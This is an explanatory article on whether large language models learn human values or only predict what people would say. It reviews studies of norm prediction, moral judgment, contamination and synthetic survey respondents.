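# Do large language models learn human values from text, or only what people would say?

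## What would it mean for a language model to know human values?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue any text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about other people, including novels, advice columns, court reports and arguments on web forums. It is full of approval and blame, so a program that predicts it well may learn a lot about what people value. Researchers disagree about how much it learns, whose values these are, and whether it knows human values or only what people would say.

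Here, a value is something that a person or group cares about and would defend as worth having, such as honesty or family loyalty. It is broader than any single opinion or act. A norm is a shared expectation about what is appropriate in a situation, such as not taking phone calls at a funeral.

### Base models and post-training

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's only task is to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far, written p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

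A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model. It continues documents, and users don't usually interact with it. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how developers such as their employer, Anthropic, do this. The developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjust its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe the assistant as a persona, meaning a character with traits and aims that the model can write as.

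The distinction between a base model and an assistant affects how to interpret almost every experiment on the subject. A base model's answer to a moral question is a prediction of how a document would continue. An assistant's answer also reflects what its developers chose to reward.

### Why predicting text takes a model of people

Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She does not know that David has long wanted the same job. He writes her a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances.

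To find that plot probable, a program needs to take account of David's aims, Linda's beliefs and the norms for friends and referees. David wants the post, which gives him a motive. Linda doesn't know this, which explains why she asked him. Readers expect a friend to be loyal and a referee to be candid, so an openly hostile letter would expose David, while a tepid one hurts Linda's chances and leaves him an excuse. If the story continues with "When Linda found out, she felt", then "betrayed" should receive a far higher probability than "grateful". If she reads the letter but never learns of David's own application, "puzzled" becomes the better guess. A program that is wrong about any of these aims, beliefs or norms will assign poor probabilities somewhere in the passage, and training penalises it for that.

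Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, which for human text includes people's thoughts and feelings. His claim is about a sufficiently good predictor. A real model might predict much of the text from shallower patterns, such as the tendency of "betrayed" to appear near "friend" and "secretly".

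In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) defends the narrower claim that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a text, and that these representations then shape what the model writes next. To demonstrate this, he trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, others believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author and no label. After the network had processed five propositions, a simple linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type of author, the network wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time.

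The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, yet the network learned to model its authors, because identifying the author helps to predict the rest of an article. Andreas concludes that a model trained on such text has no beliefs as a whole, only those of the authors it imitates. The same should be true of values. A base model trained on a web where people disagree about divorce or gun ownership should be able to continue text from either side, and the question of what the model values has no clear answer until the prompt or post-training picks out a speaker.

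Real models show some of this. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and raising or lowering that unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines a model's internal mechanisms in more detail, using stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, possibly unseen by the other. The researchers found a code that ties each character to an object and its state, and another that updates a character's beliefs when the text lets that character watch the other. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet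 4.5.

The pressure on language models to model people is real, but it does not by itself determine how well they do so. It is doubtful how robust the skill is, at least in smaller models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) followed two families of open models through training with the false-belief task, a standard test from child psychology. One character moves an object, sometimes without another character seeing, and the model must predict where the second character will look. One family, Pythia, was trained on relatively little text and performed at chance at every size. In the other, Olmo 2, only the two larger models improved, and only late in pre-training. Even then, they beat chance on the false-belief stories only when the question contained a verb such as "thinks". Such verbs also made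 models more likely to attribute a false belief to characters who had watched the move. Post-training helped the largest model, which at 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Models can also succeed on such tests because of contamination, which occurs when the training data includes test questions or their answers.

### What people say, what they do, what they would endorse, what is right

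If we asked a thousand people whether David should have written Linda an honest reference, most would probably say yes. If they were in his position, far fewer might write one. An economist who inferred their preferences from the letters they wrote, rather than from their answers, would be measuring revealed preferences. Given more facts and time to hear the arguments, some of these people might change their minds and decide that David should have declined to write at all. Whether David did wrong is a further question, since a large majority can be mistaken, as majorities in slave-owning societies were.

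A forecast of what people say or do is a descriptive prediction, whereas a statement of what they ought to do is a normative judgment. A forecast of what people would endorse after reflection is also descriptive, but it is very hard to check because the conditions it concerns seldom occur.

Text is direct evidence only of what people said. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) treats every text as the work of an agent who observes the world, forms beliefs, has desires and then decides what to write. How often something appears in text matches how often it happens in the world only if writers' beliefs are mostly accurate and what they choose to write mostly reflects those beliefs. Both conditions often fail when the subject is how people behave. People misjudge how their neighbours behave, and someone who cheats on his taxes may write warmly about honesty.

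Lin and colleagues, whose 2022 work Andreas reviews, collected questions to which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The model had learned both the popular error and, in many cases, the correction, and the prompt determined which it gave. Researchers can detect this with factual questions because they have an answer key. There is no agreed key for moral questions, so it is much harder to detect when a model repeats a common moral error.

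### The average, the spread and the single person

Even if the aim is only to predict what people say, "people" can mean several things. Suppose a survey asks 100 adults whether a grown child should give up a good job to care for a sick parent, on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly), and two models each answer the same question 100 times. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
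|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Model A predicts the average perfectly but gives an answer that no one in the survey gave. The average respondent, defined by a group's mean or most common answer, may not resemble any real member of the group. Model B reproduces the response distribution, the share of the group that picks each answer. Model A would be useless to researchers who replace survey participants with model-generated answers, which they call synthetic respondents or a silicon sample. It is an extreme case of variance collapse, in which synthetic respondents' answers vary less than real people's.

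Neither model can predict what a particular person thinks. Model A never matches the answer of a randomly chosen participant, while Model B matches it 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4²). Yet Model A's average error is smaller, 1.8 points against 1.96, because it always gives the middle answer. A researcher who scores by distance will therefore prefer Model A, even though it is never right. To predict individuals' answers well, a model needs information about them, such as their religion or their answers to other questions.

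Published results often concern only one of these targets. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, for example, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give. A model could do this well without knowing anything about how much Americans disagree.

### Having the information and being moved by it

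A con man may know exactly what his victims value, which makes him better at deceiving them but no kinder. A base model is in a similar position, though without the malice. It can use the norm against betraying a friend to write David's letter, Linda's anger or a sermon on loyalty, depending on the document.

An agent is moved by a value if it chooses differently because of it, for instance by passing up a gain that would hurt someone. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, a utility function can summarise them by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A model could predict human approval very accurately while its own choices fit a quite different utility function. Good predictions might still help with what writers on AI safety call value identification, the problem of giving an AI a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones,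 but how much that would achieve is disputed.

### The first evidence that text carries values

Human values once seemed too numerous and complicated to write down by hand. A rule against lying, for example, needs exceptions for surprise parties and for hiding a refugee from the police, and those exceptions need exceptions of their own. Work on the statistics of words suggested that a machine might collect many of these rules and exceptions without anyone listing them.

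Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Instead of reaction times, Caliskan and colleagues measured the similarity between word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers computed from the words that occur near it, here in a web crawl of 840 billion tokens. A word's score is its mean similarity to the pleasant words minus its mean similarity to the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the flowers and the insects, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the words in both groups.

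Caliskan and colleagues found that word embeddings associated flowers with pleasant words more strongly than they did insects, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original test on 32 people. European American names were also more strongly associated with pleasant words than African American names were, at 1.41 compared with 1.17 in people. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the "subjects" in the embedding tests are words, but the direction matched in every test they tried. The embeddings also reflected facts: across 50 occupations, the association of a job title with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States. The vectors do not distinguish harmless tastes from prejudices or facts, or show where people disagree. The paper's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human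 biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares the method to measuring a mean over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to observe how they differ. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) later used word statistics to predict people's attitudes to thousands of common concepts.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral judgments about acts in BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", used the model to turn each question into a vector, and computed the single direction along which these vectors varied most. Approved acts lay towards one end and disapproved acts towards the other, so they used an act's position along this direction as its moral score, from −1 to 1. The scores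 correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. The scores also depended on context, with "killing people" at −1.0 and "killing time" at 0.4.

BERT's scores did not always match people's ratings. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, although both groups of people rated it near the top of the scale. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, while the students split evenly (0.0) and the online group approved (0.8), so no single score could have matched both groups. The correlation also depended on the choice of verbs, and it became moderate or disappeared when they were picked at random. BERT's vectors did hold information about approval, but finding it took researchers who already had a fair idea of the answer. Schramowski and colleagues claim only that the model captures morality in a descriptive sense, and they warn that such models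 don't show what is actually right.

Both groups of researchers also distinguished holding this information from acting on it. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the 2016 draft, Narayanan advised against removing prejudice from a system's representation of language, because that would also damage meaning. He proposed changing how or whether the system acts on what it has learned. Schramowski and colleagues took a similar approach, using BERT's moral scores to filter out objectionable continuations as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generated text. The share of prompts in a standard test that produced at least one severely abusive continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%.

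## How well do models predict what people judge right or appropriate?

Schramowski and colleagues had to extract BERT's moral scores from its internal vectors, mostly for single verbs. Researchers can now describe a situation to a model in ordinary words and ask how people would rate it. Models predict these ratings best for everyday manners in the United States.

### Everyday manners in the United States

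Strimling and colleagues paired each of 37 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting and taking a selfie, with each of 15 situations, such as a church, an elevator and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023 they recruited 555 American adults online, and each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Every scenario received about 40 ratings, and their average served as the correct answer.

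The researchers instead asked the models to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals without comment. They asked five times for each scenario and averaged the replies. GPT-4.5, tested in May 2025, explained 89% of the variance in the human averages (R² = 0.89, a correlation of about 0.94). Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average.

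The researchers then scored each participant in the same way, by the average distance between that person's ratings and the group averages. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than all 555 participants. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates. With rounding, the model still came closer than 553 of the participants. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the study with three newer models.

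| Model | Average error (points) | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed, rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R² of the four models, at 0.91, so it was the best at predicting which behaviours people find more acceptable than others. However, its average error was larger than GPT-4.5's. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest R², at 0.82, and its estimates clustered on a few values, such as 4.25 and 8.75.

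Some of the errors were large. The table below shows each model's estimate minus the human average for six of the ten scenarios GPT-4.5 predicted worst.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
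| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it at 7.72. The other three models were within about a point of the human rating, so GPT-4.5 probably misread an odd phrase. For reading in church, Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models took it to mean someone absorbed in a book during the service. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high, and the researchers suspect that this is because books and films show the couple more often than the people they annoy. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses. It is clearer that the models tended to make similar errors, since the errors of any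 two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60 across the 555 scenarios.

### What it takes to beat an individual

The ranking against individuals is the weaker evidence, though it sounds more impressive. The participants were giving their own ratings rather than trying to match the average.

Suppose that ratings of a scenario follow a normal distribution around the average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The data are consistent with this, since the median standard error of the averages was 0.32, and 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2. The mean distance between one person's rating and the average is then

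σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 points.

Someone who knew every average exactly but answered with her own opinion would still miss by about 1.6 points, so a model that misses by 0.8 would easily outrank her. If a person's deviations on 50 scenarios are independent, her average miss will nearly always fall between 1.2 and 2.0 points, while all four models missed by less than 0.9. A model can therefore rank near the top by estimating the average fairly accurately, and its rank doesn't show that it understands manners better than the people it outranks.

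Strimling and colleagues recognise that the tasks differ, but defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than a report of a standard that the person believes others share. This is partly right, since someone who dislikes whistling may still rate whistling in the park as perfectly acceptable. But their argument would mean that the whole spread of about 2 points consists of mistakes about a common standard, and some of it is surely disagreement about what the standard should be.

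Häggström (2025) argues in the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* that the comparison was biased in favour of humans, because human answers define what counts as correct. This is true for the group, since no model could beat the average that serves as the correct answer. But it helps a single participant much less, because participants weren't asked to estimate that average.

R² avoids the problem because it compares the model's estimates directly with the averages and does not depend on how individuals score. The averages have a standard error of 0.32, so even someone who knew exactly what Americans in general would say would miss this sample's averages by about a quarter of a point. An average error of 0.68 is therefore quite good, whatever the participants' own scores were.

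### When people estimate the average too

A fair comparison gives people and models the same task. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) had 320 people and six models estimate the American averages for the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person. Their advantage is therefore real, but outperforming the average person is a more modest claim than outperforming at least 96% of participants.

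The human errors arose because people often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers, even though the question was about a population average. When 40 people rate something they disagree about, the average is seldom near 0 or 9, so a person who answers 0 for a behaviour that most people frown on will lose points despite knowing that they frown on it. Part of the models' lead may therefore be skill in turning disapproval into a number.

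Pooling changes the picture. When Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues averaged the estimates of many people, accuracy improved dramatically. Averaging the estimates of several models improved it only a little. A standard formula explains the difference. If each estimator's error has variance v, and the errors of any two estimators have correlation ρ, the average of n estimators has an error variance of

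v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding estimators shrinks the second term but not the first. People's errors are mostly idiosyncratic, so ρ is small. If ρ were zero, pooling 4 people would halve the typical error and pooling 100 would cut it by 90%. Models, however, err in the same direction. The six correlations between the models' errors in the 2025 study average 0.49. At that value, pooling four models would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, and pooling any number of models could not reduce it by more than about 30%. Repeated runs of one model also have similar errors, so asking the same model many times is of little use.

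Mixed pools of people and models did substantially better than either alone. If a pool of people and a pool of models each had a typical error of 0.8 points (an invented figure), and their errors were unrelated, the average of the two would have a typical error of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. All four models in the 2025 study put mumbling at the movies 2 to 3 points too low, and a fifth model would probably do the same. Guesses from people, who do not share the models' bias, would pull the estimate up.

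*Wisdom from Diversity* reports a similar result for a different task, in which models respond to headlines likely to elicit bias. Simply averaging several models could make the bias worse because the models were too alike, while mixed crowds of people and models were more accurate and less biased.

### Moral judgments and the problem of familiar questions

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model, unlike Delphi, a 2021 system that its developers trained directly on people's moral verdicts.

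There are two reasons for caution about that figure. First, a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the answers. If people rate three acts at −4, 0 and 4 and a model rates them at 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model rates none of the acts as wrong. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) summarises a similar result from a preregistered study by Grizzard and colleagues (2025). The model's average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, but they differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

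The other reason is contamination. The 464 scenarios came from earlier psychology studies, and a model trained on those studies, or on discussions of them, may be repeating their results. If so, it could fail on a case that nobody has written about.

The same worry applies to the manners study. Strimling and colleagues took their method and 0-to-9 scale from a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard, whose ratings may well be in the training data. Those ratings could have helped with some scenarios, but not with behaviours missing from the 1974 study, such as taking a selfie or working on a laptop. Yet eight of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors concern behaviours that study did include, such as reading, running and kissing, where a model copying the old ratings should have had an advantage.

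Outdated ratings from the 1974 study are unlikely to explain much of the result. Manners have since become more permissive, as *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) indicates. A model that relied on the old ratings should therefore be too strict, but five of those eight errors were too lenient. Scoring the models separately on behaviours that were and were not in the 1974 study would settle the question.

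The best way to deal with contamination in tests of moral judgment is to use cases that a model has probably not seen. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts dated from October 2022 to March 2023, chosen because, to the best of the researchers' knowledge, they were too recent to be in the training data of the seven models tested. Each model had to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers took the verdict in the comment with the most votes as the community's view.

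In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top comment blamed the woman. Two of the seven models agreed, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. Across the whole set, individual models differed substantially from Reddit users and agreed little with each other, but the seven together came close to the users' consensus. This fits the formula for pooling, since averaging helps when errors differ. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so their disagreement is better evidence about models in 2023 than in 2026.

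Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, transcribed 347 episodes of a Danish radio programme in which listeners send in dilemmas and a panel, usually of three guests, gives advice. Most of this material exists only as audio, which lowers the risk of contamination because it is less likely that models were trained on it. They obtained 3,023 dilemmas. In one, a woman's partner goes for walks with his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked.

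The models answered in free text. Software then extracted every course of action that the panel or the model had recommended or advised against, and checked which of these matched. Agreement was higher on some topics, such as conflicts between neighbours, than on others. Mistral Small 3.2, a small model, agreed with the panel more than the other five models did, including GPT-5. Its lead may be due to the scoring, since it is unlikely to know more about Danish manners than GPT-5. On one of the two measures, every suggestion made by only one side counts against agreement, so a model that offers a long list of options will score worse than one that offers a few obvious ones. The panel is also an imperfect standard, because guests on a popular programme may keep controversial opinions to themselves.

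Another test is to reword a familiar case and see whether a model responds to the features that matter to people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with dilemmas in which preventing some harm requires breaking a moral rule, such as killing the leader of a gang to save its hostages. They then changed one thing at a time, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's own family. They gave the full set of dilemmas to 22 models and 20 of them to 132 people.

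All three changes made both people and models more willing to break the rule, with most models shifting by 5 to 15 percentage points. People shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3 points), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did little to predict whether it would shift on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement among the models that Sauter and Schirmer highlight, at 65%, but its shifts correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated more strongly with theirs for two of the three changes, at 0.52 and 0.61. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 dilemmas,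 so the comparison of individual models is weak evidence.

Models can also respond to details that people ignore. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) replicates a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, using models in place of people. In the vignettes used in both studies, a character makes a statistical judgment involving someone's profession, and participants evaluate the character. Between 36% and 42% of people endorsed the judgment, whether the profession was butcher, construction worker or firefighter. Claude endorsed it in 61% of trials for the firefighter and in 1% or fewer for the other two. GPT-4o endorsed it in 44% of trials for the construction worker, 4% for the butcher and none for the firefighter. Testing only one profession would have led to a quite different conclusion about how human the models' judgments are.

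These four studies also differ from the manners study in that they asked the models to judge or advise rather than predict what people would say. A model may be able to predict that Reddit users will blame the person who posted and still give a gentler verdict, because its developers rewarded tact. Disagreement here is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't know what people think.

### The same verdict for different reasons

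A model that matches people's verdicts may still differ from them in the rest of its judgment. Wu and Dreher took a scenario from a published study of whistleblowing. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services he or she never provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. In the original study, two samples of 125 and 742 people rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility towards the colleague.

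Wu and Dreher prompted five models to answer as simulated participants whose ages, genders and student status resembled those of the human samples. In the smaller sample, the models did well on the usual measure, with average character ratings for the four versions of the story that correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But Wu and Dreher point out that a correlation over four points is weak evidence. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers will correlate above 0.9 about one time in twenty. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 although it rated Dr Bauer's character almost identically for staying silent and for going to the newspaper.

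The motives differed much more. The table shows how ratings on a six-point scale changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

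People thought better of Dr Bauer for reporting and saw it as a matter of duty. They did not think it showed a greater wish to help others, and they suspected Dr Bauer of more hostility towards Dr Schmitt. Every model gave Dr Bauer a higher rating for wanting to help when Dr Bauer reported, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did. People who suspected more hostility rated Dr Bauer's character lower, but this link was weaker or absent in four of the five models.

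Rescaling the models' answers would not remove these differences, because the models and the people disagree about which motives go with the act. For example, a nurse who asks a chatbot whether people would respect her for reporting a colleague may get a fairly accurate answer, but if she asks what her colleagues will suspect about her motives, the answer is likely to be too favorable.

The study uses only one story, its analyses were not preregistered, and the models it tests include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but none from 2026. Some models also gave the top rating so often that their answers varied little, which can weaken the measured link between motives and character.

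### How others react to a broken norm

Current models readily notice moral issues. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* describes a study in which models ranked, on average, in the top quarter of human annotators at detecting moral content in texts. The average annotator missed it in more than half of the texts that contained it, and the models missed it less often. But getting along with other people also requires knowing how they will respond to a moral breach, and they often do nothing.

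In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 short scenarios drawn from Reddit, such as one about a man who wears his friend's and brother's underwear. They asked 871 Americans how the offender and any observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The observers were close friends and family, more distant acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

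People's answers depended strongly on the relationship. With close friends and family, they chose to do nothing 22% of the time and to confront the person directly 35% of the time. With strangers, they chose to do nothing 60% of the time and to confront the person 8%. A stranger usually has no standing to tell someone off, and doing so may itself be rude.

The models overestimated punishment, predicting too much gossip and verbal confrontation. The smaller open models exaggerated most, overestimating gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. The three commercial models and one open model did predict more inaction from strangers. Still, predictions of whether strangers would respond with any sanction were poor, with an average F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means no missed sanctions and no false alarms. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip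 towards open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

The models made a similar error with emotions. People expected observers to feel some shame or guilt themselves, especially when a friend or relative had misbehaved (about 19% of responses). The models' figures were 4% to 11% for friends and relatives and almost zero for anyone else. They missed, for example, the embarrassment a mother feels when her son insults the host, which may lead her to apologise for him.

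These errors resemble the whistleblower results. In that study, models attributed kinder motives to a person who reports wrongdoing than people did, and here they expect more people to act against it. In both cases, the models treat enforcing a norm as more normal or more admirable than people do. Two studies with different models and tasks are too few to establish a general tendency, but a milder strictness also appears in predictions about manners. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, all four models predicted lower acceptability ratings than respondents gave, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. The models were predicting other people's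 answers, so a strict assistant persona is not an obvious explanation.

Rai and colleagues suggest that online text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, because people seldom write about the times they let something pass. They also suggest that post-training may reward clear condemnation. They tested no base models, so they cannot separate these causes. The human answers are a doubtful standard, because they record what people expect others to do, and people are known to overestimate how readily others will punish. If the raters did so here, the models' predictions are even further from how people behave than from what the raters said.

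## Can a model reproduce the answers of a whole population, and of which one?

In the studies of manners, models had to estimate one number for each scenario, the average rating. A pollster also needs to know how many people pick each answer, and how the answers differ between groups such as Republicans and Democrats. To get this from a language model, researchers have it take a survey thousands of times, each time answering as a different person.

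### How researchers make synthetic respondents

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the method and named it silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Study and had it answer for them. In one result, cited in *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated voters had an average probability of 39.1% of choosing Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election, compared with 40.4% among the real participants. Argyle and colleagues compared groups, not individuals, so the close match doesn't show whether GPT-3 assigned Romney votes to the participants who chose him.

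Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to apply the method to 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. They proceeded roughly as follows.

1. For each real participant, they took 14 facts from the survey, such as age, religion, ethnicity, education and job.
2. A program turned these facts into a description addressed to the model ("You are a 52-year-old woman with two children", and so on) and told the model to answer as that person.
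3. The program added survey questions with their answer options. One asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).
4. The model generated an answer to each question. The same description can produce different answers from one run to the next, so the researchers collected 30 sets of answers per participant.
5. They compared the averages and the spread of the 60,360 sets with the real survey.

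They did this both with a fresh session for each small block of questions, the usual practice, and with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. Using one prompt cost half as much and was no less accurate.

A researcher can also skip the imaginary people and ask a model directly what percentage of a group would pick each answer. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) notes that these estimates are generally more accurate. But they produce no individual records, so a researcher cannot break the results down by a new characteristic, and the figures for men and women may not be consistent with the figure for everyone.

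### Pew's synthetic polls

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a much more elaborate test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in September 2026. Its researchers built a "digital twin" for each member of its survey panel who had answered a particular poll. Each twin's profile included the person's income, county, church attendance and past votes, plus 71 answers the person had given in a 2025 survey of political attitudes. In the role of a social scientist, GPT-5.1 then wrote a short commentary on what each profile implied. The researchers gave each twin the poll questions one at a time, along with its answers to the earlier ones, in the same language and order as its human counterpart had received them.

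The researchers first simulated 6,700 panelists who had answered a poll in January 2026, then compared the simulated and real percentages for each answer option. Pew Research Center reports an average error of 13.3 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 11.4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Sampling error in a poll of that size is one or two points.

| Opinion | Real respondents | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
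|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Their side has been losing more often than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all cases | 23% | 13% | 16% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | 37% | 49% | 32% |
| Abortion should be illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% | 49% |
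| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |

Two models with similar average errors can disagree about what the majority thinks. On abortion, the average gap across the four answers is 10.5 points for Opus and 10 for GPT. But Opus put the share who want abortion legal in all or most cases at 62%, close to the real 60%, while GPT put it at 48%, which made the majority a minority. Someone who had only these two estimates could not tell which was right.

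GPT's answers tended to fall at the ends of a scale and Opus's in the middle. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% of their GPT twins and 46% of their Opus twins.

Models other than GPT have also produced near-unanimous opinions. In its main analysis, which covers three polls, Pew Research Center found that 98% of the synthetic public thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real respondents. Every synthetic respondent thought China had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of people. On 47% of the questions, at least one answer option got no synthetic responses, which never happened in the human polls.

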